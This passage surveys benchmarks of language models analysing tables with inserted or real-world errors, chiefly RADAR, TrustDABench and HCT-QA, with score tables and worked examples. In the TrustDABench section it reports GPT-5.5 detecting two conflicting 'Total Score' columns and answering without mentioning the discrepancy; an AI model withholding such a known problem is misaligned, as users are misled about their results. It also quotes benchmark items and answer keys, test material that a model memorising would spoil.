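*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, all of which could run code, on 2,340 altered versions of data-analysis tasks. One part of the benchmark makes changes that don't affect the answer, such as spreading a table across several sheets or converting its units. Claude Sonnet 5 did best in this part, failing 9.10% of the altered versions of questions it had originally answered correctly, while GPT-5.5 failed 13.23%. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation, since a model can also get an unchanged question wrong on a second try.

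Shuffling rows or columns did little damage. For all eight models, the most harmful change was to add rows that weren't real observations, such as totals or test entries, even though the table clearly marked them as such.

In the other part, Shi and colleagues removed necessary information or added contradictions that nobody could resolve from the files. They gave one point for the right response, which was to decline or ask for clarification, and half a point for mentioning the problem but answering anyway. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at only 24.21%. The average across all models was 16.49% when information was missing and 0.46% when it was contradictory.

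In one of these tasks, a spreadsheet of staff evaluations has two columns called "Total Score". GPT-5.5 compared them and found that they differed in 399 rows. It then used the first, because the software had renamed the second "Total Score.1", and reported that 58.48% of staff were high performers. The other column gives 69.79%, but GPT-5.5's answer didn't mention the discrepancy. Warning the models about such problems raised their scores considerably, especially for the stronger ones, but the scores remained low. The warning that Dutta and colleagues used might not help here, because it tells the model to correct the table, and the spreadsheet doesn't show which column is right.

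## RADAR: errors inserted into clean tables

RADAR tables have a sound layout but some wrong values, whereas the distortions in the last section mostly moved correct values to the wrong place. A taxi fare may be −1.00, for example, or a runner's finishing time may be twelve hours too late. Gu and colleagues built the benchmark to test what they call data awareness, the ability to notice data artifacts and handle them sensibly during an analysis. It has 53 tasks, each a question about one of 27 public tables on topics such as New York taxi rides, Olympic medals and nurses' pay. They turned these tasks into 2,980 items by varying the size of the table and the type of error.

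### Cleaning the tables, then damaging them

Twelve data-science experts found and cleaned the tables and wrote a question about each one. If a table had fewer than 20 columns, they were told to invent more that were consistent with the rest. They were also told to write tasks that leading models would get wrong once the table contained errors. RADAR's errors are therefore probably harder than a random sample of errors in public data, and its scores don't show how often a model would fail on an ordinary table.

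For each task, a second team wrote one Python function that computes the answer and up to five others that each insert a different type of error.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing data | A taxi ride has no distance |
| Bad value | A fare is −1, or a cell contains "TEST" |
| Outlier | A short taxi ride costs $10,000 |
| Inconsistent formatting | One column has "22 lbs", "22 pounds" and "weight = 22" |
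| Inconsistent logic | A ride ends before it starts |

Inconsistent formatting most resembles the varied country names in the first section's table of orders. Inconsistent logic is harder to spot because each entry can look normal on its own, so a model has to compare columns or rows to find the error.

Each function alters at least one row and at most 10% of the rows, targeting rows that matter to the question. For example, if the question is about rides of more than six miles, some of the errors must be in those rides. Gu and colleagues designed the errors so that a program that ignores them returns a wrong answer or crashes. However, Zhang and colleagues later reviewed 154 of the damaged items by hand and found that 13 had no error that could affect the answer.

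A damaged table contains only one type of error, and nothing else in it should be wrong. This makes it easy to tell which type of error caused a failure, but it probably also makes the errors easier to find than in raw data. A fare of −1 stands out in a table that an expert has just cleaned. Raw taxi data might also have refunds, zero-mile rides and blank cells, and one error can make another harder to repair. For instance, a missing journey time is easy to work out from the pickup and drop-off times, unless one of those is wrong too.

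### What counts as the right answer

Each damaged item involves three tables. The experts prepared the clean table, and the perturbed table is a copy of it with errors inserted. The recovered table is the perturbed table after the repair that the benchmark's makers consider correct, which may replace a value or drop a row. The answer key is *A* = *f*(*Q*, *R*), where the function *f* computes the answer from the question *Q* and the recovered table *R*. The model receives the question and the perturbed table, and has to give *A*.

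Gu and colleagues illustrate this with three taxi rides and the question "What is the average fare per mile?" In the version with bad values, the third fare is −1.00 instead of 28.75.

| Ride | Miles | True fare | Fare per mile | Fare in the perturbed table | Fare per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 18.50 | 3.49 | 18.50 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 25.00 | 3.05 | 25.00 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 28.75 | 4.11 | −1.00 | −0.14 |
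| Average | | | 3.55 | | 2.13 |

A program that uses the fares as recorded returns 2.13. The third fare can't be worked out from the perturbed table, so the correct repair is to drop that ride and average the other two, which makes the answer key 3.27. The true average was 3.55, but the key is reasonable because 3.27 is the best answer that the remaining data support.

The illustration has another bad value, a drop-off time of 99:99 on the second ride. This time doesn't affect the fare per mile, but a program that discards every row with a bad value would drop that ride too and return 3.49. A good repair therefore depends on the question as well as the table.

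In this example, "average fare per mile" could also mean the total fare divided by the total distance, which is 72.25 / 20.5, or 3.52, on the clean table. The actual RADAR task avoids most of this ambiguity by giving a formula, the total amount divided by the trip distance, and by specifying two decimal places.

Answers must match the key exactly, except that decimals can be off by one unit in the last place, so 3.26 and 3.28 also pass when the key is 3.27. Even a trivial error in the table can therefore make a model lose the point. One version of the real taxi table has 171 rides. If one seven-mile ride had a fare of −$1.00 instead of $28.75, the average fare per mile would change by about two cents, which few analysts would worry about. If the same ride had a fare of $10,000, the average would rise by more than $8. A model that overlooks either error loses one point, so RADAR's scores measure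 how often models get the exact answer, not how misleading their wrong answers are.

Gu and colleagues accept only one repair per item. They chose tasks with what they considered an objectively correct repair, and they acknowledge that this excludes cases where several repairs are plausible. Some of the tasks they kept may still be debatable. One task is to total the passengers across taxi rides, and a table in the paper lists one ride with 17 passengers and another with 32. The prompt tells models to discard rows with suspect data that they can't recover, but in a total, discarding a ride is the same as assuming it carried nobody. Assuming one passenger for each of these rides, as in the other rides shown, would probably give a more accurate total.

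The scoring also depends only on a model's answer, not on what else it tells the user. A model gets full marks for answering 3.27 without mentioning the faulty fare, and none for pointing out the fault and asking what to do. TrustDABench gives credit for asking for clarification, but only when the problem can't be resolved from the files.

### Scores with and without code

The main test has 313 items, made up of the 53 tasks with clean tables and 260 damaged versions. Each table has 10 columns and takes up about 8,000 tokens. Models answered either by direct prompting or as code agents with up to five steps, and in both cases the prompt contained the whole table. These are the results for six of the models as code agents. The second column of scores is the unweighted average across the five types of error.

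| Model, with code | Clean | Average with errors | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5% | 13.6% | 20.8% | 9.4% | 8.3% | 15.1% | 14.3% |
| o3-mini | 75.5% | 44.9% | 43.4% | 43.4% | 33.3% | 79.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1% | 48.7% | 37.7% | 41.5% | 60.4% | 73.6% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 52.8% | 39.6% | 47.2% | 64.6% | 64.2% | 48.2% |
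| o4-mini | 100% | 61.8% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 54.7% | 64.6% | 73.6% | 44.6% |

In their introduction, Gu and colleagues write that o4-mini's performance drops by 59% on perturbed tables. This is the difference between its 100% score on clean tables and its 41.1% score on tables with inconsistent logic, the type it handled worst. Its average drop across the five types was about 38 points.

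A model's score on the clean tables was a poor predictor of its score on the tables with errors. o4-mini beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 15 points on the clean tables, but their averages on the tables with errors were almost identical. GPT-4.1 missed one question on the clean tables and DeepSeek-R1 missed eight, but DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on the tables with errors. Each score for a single error type comes from about 50 questions and has a margin of error of up to about 13 points, so small differences between individual scores may be due to chance.

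The same models did much worse without code:

| Model, without code | Clean | Average with errors | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 0% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.0% | 14.3% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 6.2% | 28.3% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.0% | 26.3% | 22.6% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 32.1% | 19.6% |
| o3-mini | 73.6% | 35.6% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 18.8% | 66.0% | 17.9% |
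| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% | 56.6% | 47.9% | 56.6% | 42.9% |
| o4-mini | 83.0% | 53.9% | 49.1% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 73.6% | 32.1% |

Many of these failures have nothing to do with errors in the data. On the clean table of 171 taxi rides, GPT-4.1 worked out the cost per mile for ten rides, found that they averaged 6.80, and then submitted a guess of 7.13 for the whole table. It also answered six more questions correctly on tables with inconsistent formatting than on clean ones, presumably by chance. Direct prompting is therefore a poor test of data awareness in models that can't do the arithmetic.

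For the two strongest models, the benefit of code depended on the type of error. o4-mini gained 27 points on tables with outliers, and Gemini gained 23 on tables with missing data. Neither improved on bad values, and both stayed below 45% on inconsistent logic. One line of code can find a blank cell or an extreme number, but checking that two columns agree requires the model to first identify which columns to compare.

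Code agents also made mistakes unrelated to the inserted errors. In one item with missing data, o4-mini's program computed the correct answer, an average of 52,786 nurses per state. The model then redid the calculation without code and submitted 51,738.

### The warning in every prompt

All these scores come from models that were warned about errors. The system prompt listed the five types, gave examples of each, and told the models to recover faulty values from other data where reasonable, without specifying which errors, if any, a particular table had. A person who asks for an average fare doesn't usually supply such a list. In the distortion study, a warning raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so RADAR's scores would probably be lower without one.

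Gu and colleagues also found a case where a warning may have done harm on a clean table. One task gives the position of a moving object at successive times and asks for its average speed. On the clean version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using code, applied a standard outlier rule that discards any value too far outside the middle half of the data. None of the movements was unreasonable, so the rule removed genuine measurements and Gemini got the wrong average. Gu and colleagues describe this as applying a template without regard to the data. The same behavior may explain some of Gemini's other failures on clean tables, but o4-mini's perfect score with the same prompt shows that a model can follow the warning without treating valid data as errors.

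### Dropping a row or restoring a value

Gu and colleagues left out formatting errors and divided the other damaged items by the repair they required. In 102 items, the model had to work out the correct value from other cells. In the other 105, the table didn't contain enough information to do that, so the model had to drop the affected rows.

| Model | Restoring values, without code | Restoring values, with code | Dropping rows, without code | Dropping rows, with code |
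|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 31.4% | 35.6% | 25.8% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% | 31.4% | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| o4-mini | 47.6% | 44.8% | 49.0% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.5% | 56.2% | 47.1% | 62.4% |

Code helped all four models more with dropping rows than with restoring values. Dropping rows is routine, and a program can often do it without the model identifying what went wrong. To restore a value, a model first has to work out which other cells determine it.

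In one of its failures, GPT-4.1 found the error but corrected it wrongly. The question asks for the average age of Olympic gold medallists, with each gold medal counted separately. GPT-4.1 wrote a program that found three gold-medal rows with an age of −1, and it sensibly tried to restore the ages. But it used the average of each athlete's ages in their other gold-medal rows, when it should have used the age from another row for the same athlete at the same Games. Under GPT-4.1's method, an athlete who won again four and eight years later would be listed as six years too old.

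With inconsistent logic, a model may never notice that there is anything to restore. Another question asks how many long-distance runners finished between midnight and noon. These three started the same race at 08:00 and finished the next day:

| Runner | Time taken | Recorded finish | Start plus time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 h 20 min 26 s | 09:20:26 | 09:20:26 |
| B | 25 h 31 min 15 s | 21:31:15 | 09:31:15 |
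| C | 25 h 55 min 42 s | 09:55:42 | 09:55:42 |

Runner B's recorded finish time, 21:31:15, is twelve hours too late. It looks plausible by itself, but two other columns give the time B took, and both show that B finished in the morning. o3-mini, working without code, used only the finish column and left B out of its count. The Wisconsin cities in the previous section posed a similar problem.

A model can also answer correctly without detecting the error. One task is to calculate the average age gap between actors playing couples in which the man is at least 15 years older. In the version with outliers, the gap between Gene Kelly and Leslie Caron in *An American in Paris* is listed as 105 years instead of 19, and four other gaps also exceed 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five errors without code, corrected them from the actors' birth years, and reached the right average, 20.98. However, a program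 that calculated every gap from the birth years would have given the same answer without using the faulty column.

Some repairs succeed partly by luck. In a task about the return on film budgets, a few cells contained text such as "549444574.0 dollars". DeepSeek-V3 wrote a program that removed everything except digits and decimal points from the budget column, and it got the right answer. Another column, which the question didn't need, contained the entry "$10,823,267 2013 adjusted dollars". The same code would have joined the two numbers in that entry, turning a budget of about $11 million into $108 billion.

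### The effect of table size

Gu and colleagues measured the effect of table size on ten of the tasks, using tables of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens with 5, 10 or 20 columns. Programs insert the errors and compute the answers, so the question and the type of error stay the same as the table grows.

Without code, models' accuracy fell sharply as tables got larger and was close to zero at 16,000 tokens. For a given number of tokens, models did better when the table had more columns and fewer rows. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because models tended to go through the table one row at a time, so each extra row meant more written reasoning and arithmetic. Code agents' accuracy hardly changed with the size or shape of the table.

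This stability may not extend to much larger tables. Even 16,000 tokens is only a few hundred rows of taxi rides, a tiny fraction of a typical BIRD database. The code agents also had the full table in their prompt, so they could spot a strange entry by reading. If a table is too long for the prompt, an agent sees only the parts it prints, and it has to decide which checks to run before it has seen what is wrong.

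More reasoning generally helped models that worked without code, though o4-mini did better than o3-mini while writing less. Code agents benefited less, including when Gu and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high.

### Models tested in 2026

In August and September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested five newer models on the same 313 items. The models' overall scores combine results on clean and damaged tables. The o4-mini figures are included for comparison and were calculated from Gu and colleagues' results.

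| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen Plus | 11.8% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.2% | 56.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.4% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 49.8% | 59.7% |
| o4-mini (2025) | about 59% | about 68% |

The scores suggest that the problem remains for the cheaper models that many people use. The comparison doesn't mean that models have become worse at handling errors. None of the five is among the strongest models of 2026, and the settings differed. For example, o4-mini ran with high reasoning effort, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran with its thinking mode off.

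MiniMax-M2.5 is the only model in the table that did worse with code, perhaps partly because it had trouble with the procedure. In another experiment, where Zhang and colleagues asked models only to find the errors, almost a quarter of MiniMax's code-agent runs ended without a valid submission. In RADAR, a run without a valid submission counts as a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues also report results by error type for Qwen Plus, using a version in which the model first inspected the table five times. The inspections made little difference to its overall score of 55.0%. It answered 46 of the 53 clean questions correctly (87%), but only 18 of the 53 with inconsistent logic (34%). Its scores for the other error types ranged from 47% to 58%. Inconsistent logic had also been the hardest type for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier.

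*SleuthBench* (2026) tested stronger models on 76 data-quality questions, which they answered with Python. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.8%, Claude Fable 5 85.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 77.6%, so even the best model got more than one question in eight at least partly wrong. These scores aren't comparable with RADAR's because the questions are different, and newer models have since replaced some of those tested.

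## Marked errors and repaired tables: where wrong answers come from

RADAR's scores show that errors in a table lead to wrong answers, but not where the models fail. A model may overlook an error, find it but handle it badly, or make a mistake in the later calculation. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues gave three models the same RADAR questions with three versions of each table: unchanged, with the relevant errors marked, and with those errors repaired. Using code, the models correctly answered between a quarter and a half of the questions from the unchanged tables, somewhat more from the marked tables, and more than nine in ten from the repaired ones.

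### Editing a value or dropping a row

A critical cell, as defined in the first section, is both erroneous and relevant to the question. A critical row contains at least one such cell. Suppose the question is "What is the average order total?" and the table has these four invented orders:

| Order | Units | Unit price | Total | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $5 | $10 | Post |
| 2 | 3 | $4 | | Post |
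| 3 | 4 | | | Van |
| 4 | 1 | $8 | $8 | TEST |

The courier entry "TEST" is clearly an error, but it isn't critical because the courier doesn't affect the average. The missing totals of orders 2 and 3 are critical. Order 2 must have cost 3 × $4 = $12, so the right action is to edit the cell. Nothing in the table gives the price for order 3, so the right action is to drop the row. The correct average is then (10 + 12 + 8) / 3, or $10, while a program that skips every blank total returns $9.

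Zhang and colleagues use the same rule, editing a row if the table supports every correction it needs and dropping it otherwise. Four paid undergraduates, working in two pairs, applied the rule to 154 damaged RADAR items. Both members of a pair reviewed each item independently, and one of the researchers checked their work and settled disagreements. They found 1,162 critical rows in 141 of the items, an average of about eight per item, and none in the other 13.

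### The same questions with three tables

In the marked tables, a label around each critical cell identified it as an error but left the faulty value in place. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the marks were reliable, and that they should correct a marked value if the table supported a replacement and otherwise exclude the row. In the repaired tables, the researchers had already corrected the values and removed the rows to be excluded, and they told the models to treat the table as final. In the example of the four orders, the marked table would flag the two blank totals, while the repaired table would show $12 for order 2 and omit order 3.

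| Model | Original table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus, with code | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, with code | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, with code | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |
| Qwen Plus, without code | 16.2% | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, without code | 35.7% | 31.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, without code | 18.8% | 22.7% | 37.0% |

With code, the models scored between 39.0 and 59.1 percentage points higher on repaired tables than on marked ones, a difference far too large to be chance. Marking the errors raised accuracy by only 8 to 11 points. Each of those gains has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 13 points, so none is convincing by itself, but all three are positive and the benefit is probably real. The models already had RADAR's standard warning to look for errors and to recover or discard faulty data, so the marks added little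 except the errors' locations, which weren't enough for the models to match their accuracy on repaired tables.

Without code, Qwen Plus and GPT-5 Mini got most questions wrong even when the tables had no errors left to repair, so their main problem was the calculation.

A benchmark with clean values would report something like the scores on the repaired tables. At 98.1%, Qwen Plus would seem to have almost mastered these questions, although it answers fewer than half correctly when the errors are still there. Such a benchmark measures the computation that follows repair, which these models do much better than the repair itself. It also hides differences between the three models, which, with code, are within about 5 points of each other on the repaired tables and 22 points apart on the original ones.

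### What else a repaired table gives away

Some of the gap between marked and repaired tables may arise because the repaired table settles which repair the answer key expects, not because models are unable to make repairs. Given the marked version of the four orders, a model might estimate the missing price in order 3 from the prices of the other orders. An analyst could defend that choice if the products were similar, but RADAR would count the answer as wrong. The reviewers also used the answer key to check the results of their repairs, though not to find errors or pick replacement values, so a correct calculation on a repaired table should nearly always match the key.

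Disagreements of this kind probably don't explain most of the gap, because Gu and colleagues avoided tasks with several plausible repairs, and the prompt for the marked tables stated the edit-or-drop rule. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap they do explain. It would help to add a fourth state in which each marked cell also carried the word "edit" or "drop" but no new value. A sharp rise in accuracy would mean that the models had mostly been choosing a different action from the one in the key, while a smaller rise or none would mean that they had mostly failed to work out the right values.

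The instruction to treat the repaired table as final may have helped too. In other experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where Qwen Plus was still looking for errors, it answered 46 to 49 of RADAR's 53 clean items correctly (87% to 92%), compared with 98.1% on the repaired tables. The 154 reviewed items cover only 34 of the 53 tasks, and those may be easier. A model told to look for errors may also sometimes "repair" good data, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it discarded genuine measurements as outliers.

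The 13 items without a critical row have little effect on the result. Their repaired tables are identical to the originals, so any change in accuracy on them must come from the instructions or from chance. Even if a model got all 13 wrong in the marked state and right in the repaired state, they would add only 8.4 points to the gap.

These 13 items do reveal a small flaw in RADAR, where every inserted error is meant to spoil a naive calculation. Qwen Plus, with code, got only three of the 154 repaired items wrong, so it must have answered at least 10 of these 13 correctly from tables that still contained the inserted errors. In those items, the errors made no difference.

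### Errors near the top of a table

A model has to find an error before it can repair it. In earlier experiments, reordering a table could change a model's final answer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reordering also changes which errors the model finds. They used 60 of the reviewed items, 12 for each type of error, with questions that don't depend on row order.

Their measure is the complete discovery rate, the percentage of tables in which the model names every critical row. Naming extra rows doesn't lower the score, but a table counts as a failure if the model misses even one critical row out of eight.

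One experiment moved the critical rows as a block through five positions, from the top of the table to the bottom. Another spread them further apart while keeping their average position fixed. Both experiments repeated each arrangement with three different orders of the remaining rows.

| Model | Block at top | Block at bottom | Close together | Spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus, without code | 61.1% | 72.8% | 72.3% | 56.1% |
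| MiniMax-M2.5, without code | 47.8% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini, without code | 43.9% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 46.3% |
| Qwen Plus, with code | 66.1% | 73.3% | 72.1% | 69.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, with code | 38.3% | 43.3% | 44.4% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini, with code | 68.9% | 72.2% | 70.2% | 68.2% |

Without code, all three models did better when the critical rows came late in the table or close together. Much of the position effect came from placing these rows at the very top. Moving the block of critical rows from the first position to the second raised MiniMax's score from 47.8% to 60.6%, and moving it further down brought no more gains. The same move accounted for 7.8 of Qwen Plus's 11.7 points of improvement. The cause is unclear because the researchers had no access to the models' internal calculations.

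When the critical rows were spread out, the models tended to miss only a few of them. For Qwen Plus without code, the complete discovery rate fell by 16 points, but the average share of critical rows it found fell only from 81.8% to 77.0%. Even one missed row can make a sum or an average wrong.

With code, the differences were smaller, and none was clearly larger than chance would produce. This makes sense because a program that checks a whole column for blanks or negative numbers gives the same result in any row order.

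Spreading errors apart also made them harder to find outside RADAR. Zhang and colleagues took 41 WikiSQL tables, blanked three cells in each that mattered to the question, and tested two other models without code. Qwen-Turbo found all three blanks in 80.5% of tables when the affected rows were together, but in only 48.0% when they were far apart. For the small open model Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 64.2% to 35.0%, even though blanks ought to be among the easiest errors to spot. Position mattered less consistently here, and Qwen3-8B did worst when the block of affected rows was in the middle of the table.

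### Five shuffled copies

If a model overlooks different errors in different row orders, showing it several orders should help it find more of them. Zhang and colleagues built a workflow on this idea:

1. Shuffle the rows five times, and have the model inspect each copy in a separate conversation and list the suspicious rows.
2. Merge the five lists, keeping every row that appears in at least one.
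3. Give a code agent the original table, the question, the merged list, and written guidance on when to edit a value, drop a row or change nothing.
4. Have the agent check each suspicious row, repair a copy of the table, and answer the question from that copy.

They tested it on all 313 items of RADAR's main test, including the clean ones.

| Model | Ordinary code agent | Workflow | Gain in points |
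|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 56.9% | 60.7% | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.7% | 67.7% | 8.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.2% | 49.5% | 8.3 |
| Qwen Plus | 54.0% | 64.9% | 10.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 32.6% | 51.1% | 18.5 |

GPT-5 Mini's gain could be chance. MiniMax's gain is less impressive than it looks, because MiniMax scores 44.4% when it answers without code, only 6.7 points below its score with the workflow. The workflow also takes a lot of compute, because it adds five readings of the full table and a repair turn to the five responses that the agent may use to answer.

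Variations on the workflow with Qwen Plus show that both finding and handling errors matter. The ordinary code agent scored 54.0%. The score was 57.5% with the detailed guidance but no list of suspicious rows, 58.5% with the list but only general guidance, and 64.9% with the list and the detailed guidance together.

Finding more of the critical rows raised accuracy surprisingly little. Five inspections of the table in its original order found every critical row in 58.9% of the 141 items that had any, while five inspections of shuffled copies found them all in 78.7%. Accuracy on the full test rose only from 60.7% to 64.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

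Many answers were wrong even when the list contained every critical row. With Qwen Plus, the list was complete in this sense for 111 items, and the agent answered 57 of them correctly with general guidance and 72 with detailed guidance. MiniMax improved from 30 to 40 correct out of 82, and GLM-4.5-Air only from 37 to 40 out of 94.

These results suggest indirectly that disagreements with the answer key are a minor part of the problem. The detailed guidance explains when to edit and when to drop, so it should have prevented many such disagreements, but Qwen Plus still got 39 of the 111 items wrong. The guidance helped most with inconsistent formatting, where correct answers rose from 28 to 38 out of 53, but the right repair there is to read the value properly, which leaves little to disagree about. On bad values, where a model often has to decide whether to drop a row, correct answers fell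 from 28 to 25. This evidence is limited because the guidance may not match RADAR's expectations in every case.

The agent's task in the workflow is harder than answering from a marked table because the list includes false leads. For Qwen Plus, the list included at least one row in 10 of the 13 items that had no critical row. On the other 141 items, the full workflow produced 88 correct answers (62%), whereas Qwen Plus must have answered at least 138 correctly with the repaired tables.

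### Cleaning a table before anyone asks a question

Automatic cleaning can also happen once, before anyone asks a question, which saves computation if people will ask many questions about the same table. In *NormTab*, Nahid and Rafiei (2024) had a language model rewrite Wikipedia tables so that SQL could handle them. The model puts dates in one format, removes commas from numbers, splits cells that hold several facts, and transposes tables whose headers run down the side. GPT-3.5 then writes a query for each question. With the cleaned tables, its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 61.2% on WikiTableQuestions and from 62.3% to 68.9% on TabFact.

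NormTab standardises values but doesn't check whether they are true. It would turn "12,500" into a number that a program can add, but it wouldn't detect that a runner's finishing time was twelve hours late. It can also lower accuracy, which improved for 67% of the tables in WikiTableQuestions but fell for 9%. When Nahid and Rafiei checked 100 tables by hand, the date and number conversions were always correct, but 13% of column splits and 18% of other value clean-ups were wrong.

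Newer models need this kind of help less. Najpande, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *QUIETT*, reran NormTab with Gemini 2.5 on WikiTableQuestions and got 56.2%, while Gemini scored 72.9% by reading the original tables and reasoning step by step. Much of this difference comes from using SQL. Gemini scored 52.5% when it reasoned and then wrote SQL for the original tables, so NormTab may still have helped a little.

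The paper's own method, which also answers with SQL, does better, with 78.6% accuracy. It first has a model invent 12 to 20 test questions about a table to reveal what would be hard to query, such as a column that combines a result with a score ("W 24-17"). The model then plans the changes and carries them out, mostly with code. Without the test questions, accuracy fell to 52.1%, about the same as with no cleaning. Even the full method made results worse for 9% of web tables, usually because it couldn't cleanly split a cell that held several values.

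Najpande and colleagues require their method to keep all the original information, which is sensible when nobody knows what the questions will be. But the method therefore can't drop a row, and many RADAR items require dropping one. In the table of four orders, order 3 has to be dropped to calculate the average total but kept to count the units the shop sold, so a method that cleans the table in advance can't make the right choice for both.

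### Cleaning a table for a particular question

*AutoPrep* (Fan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) prepares the table after it receives the question. In one example, the question is which country won the most medals, and the table lists cyclists with a country code in each name. The system creates a country column and makes entries such as "ITA" and "Italia" consistent. This is the same problem as "USA" and "U.S." in the five orders of the first section. AutoPrep scored 12.2 points higher on WikiTableQuestions and 13.2 points higher on TabFact than earlier methods that didn't prepare the table. Its lead over methods that did was only about 3 and 2 points.

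Fan and colleagues attribute 84% of GPT-4's errors on WikiTableQuestions and 76% on TabFact to poor preparation of the tables. Preparation here includes deriving new columns and removing irrelevant ones, so these figures don't mean that the tables were full of mistakes. The researchers left out missing values and duplicates because these are less common in current benchmarks. The gains on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence of how well such a system would handle the errors in RADAR.

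Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) make a closer comparison in *AutoDCWorkflow*, testing cleaning on 142 questions about 96 small tables, many with inserted errors. One question, about a table of Chicago food inspections, is which main types of facility are in the highest risk category. The answer from the uncleaned table is "SCHOOOL, RESTUARANT, school, GROCRY STORE". In the researchers' system, a language model picks the relevant columns, inspects them, and chooses one cleaning operation at a time until it finds no more problems in them.

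An answer's F1 score is 1 when it contains every correct item and nothing else. The average F1 was 0.22 with the uncleaned tables, 0.52 after cleaning by Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.63 after cleaning by Gemma 2 27B. When Gemma had to write the whole cleaning procedure in one step, the average was only 0.30. These are small, old models, so current ones would probably do better.

The system has six operations, such as trimming spaces and merging spellings, and each works on a single column, so the system can't repair a contradiction between columns. Li and colleagues also found no single right way to clean a table, because different people choose different operations. They call their expert's procedures a "silver" standard for this reason, and they score the answers separately from the procedures. In one case, two models used fewer steps than the expert and still got the right answer.

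Some recent work treats repair as a separate problem. In *TabClean* (2026), language models write a reusable cleaning program from a few human-corrected examples, and each proposed repair must come with the evidence it needs. Filling in a missing value, for example, requires a source that determines it exactly. In the table of four orders, order 2 would pass this test and order 3 would fail. *Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair* (2026) assumes that a perfect detector has already located the errors, much as in the marked tables of Zhang and colleagues, whose results suggest that most of the difficulty would remain even with such a detector.

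## Spreadsheets and reports with their original layout

Researchers inserted the faults in RADAR and the distorted Wikipedia tables, so they knew what had changed and how to repair it. Other benchmarks use tables in their original layouts, and most of these layouts aren't faulty. A statistics office may put months under years and group rows beneath bold headings to save space and suit human readers, but a program that expects a flat table can't use such a table directly.

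*HCT-QA* (Ahmad, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) calls tables that keep their original layout "human-centric tables". It includes 1,880 of them taken from PDFs: 958 from Qatar's National Planning Council, 575 from research papers, 219 from the US Census Bureau and 128 from Pakistan's government statistics. More than 900 have hierarchical column headers. Many also have rows or columns of totals, which a program could mistake for ordinary data.

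### Four labels for one number

One of the research papers compares hospital visits between January 15 and July 15 in 2019 and 2020. Part of its table looks like this, with HTN short for hypertension:

| Parameter | | 2019 | | 2020 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | n | % | n | % |
| Reason for visit | HTNu | 193 | 5.0 | 175 | 5.5 |
| | Other | 3,635 | 95.0 | 3,010 | 94.5 |
| Diagnosis at hospital admission | HTN | 224 | 6.0 | 178 | 5.7 |
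| | Other | 3,532 | 94.0 | 2,958 | 94.3 |

Suppose the question is how many patients in the 2020 period had a diagnosis other than hypertension. A reader has to:

1. find the diagnosis group, whose label appears only beside its first row;
2. go down to "Other" within that group;
3. find the 2020 heading, which covers two columns; and
4. choose the column of counts (n) instead of the percentages.

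The answer is 2,958. A model that gets one step wrong still returns a plausible entry: 3,010 if it uses the other row called "Other", 3,532 if it uses 2019, and 94.3 if it uses the wrong column under 2020.

A tidy version of the table would store the number in a record with all four of its labels, so a query could find it by matching them. In the original layout, a reader has to work out two of the labels from their position. HTML can record that the 2020 heading covers two columns, but CSV can't, so the heading appears above only the first column and the model has to infer what the blank above the second means.

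### Scores on HCT-QA

HCT-QA has 9,835 questions about its real tables. The researchers wrote 3,248 themselves, and a GPT model wrote the rest from images of the tables. Annotators discarded the 4% of the model's questions that made no sense, rewrote the 24% that were ambiguous, and made minor corrections to nearly half of its answers. Complicated layouts make it easy to make mistakes in an answer key. Ahmad and colleagues inspected 206 questions from HiTab, an earlier benchmark with hierarchical headers, and judged 22% of the answers incorrect.

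The benchmark also includes 4,679 synthetic tables with similar layouts. The scores below are averages over the four real sources and the synthetic tables, which the models received as HTML. F1 gives partial credit, so an answer of "Apple" scores 0.67 when the correct answer is "Apple, 300". The stricter measure is the share of answers that contain every correct value, even if they also contain extra ones.

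| Model | F1 | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 54.8% |
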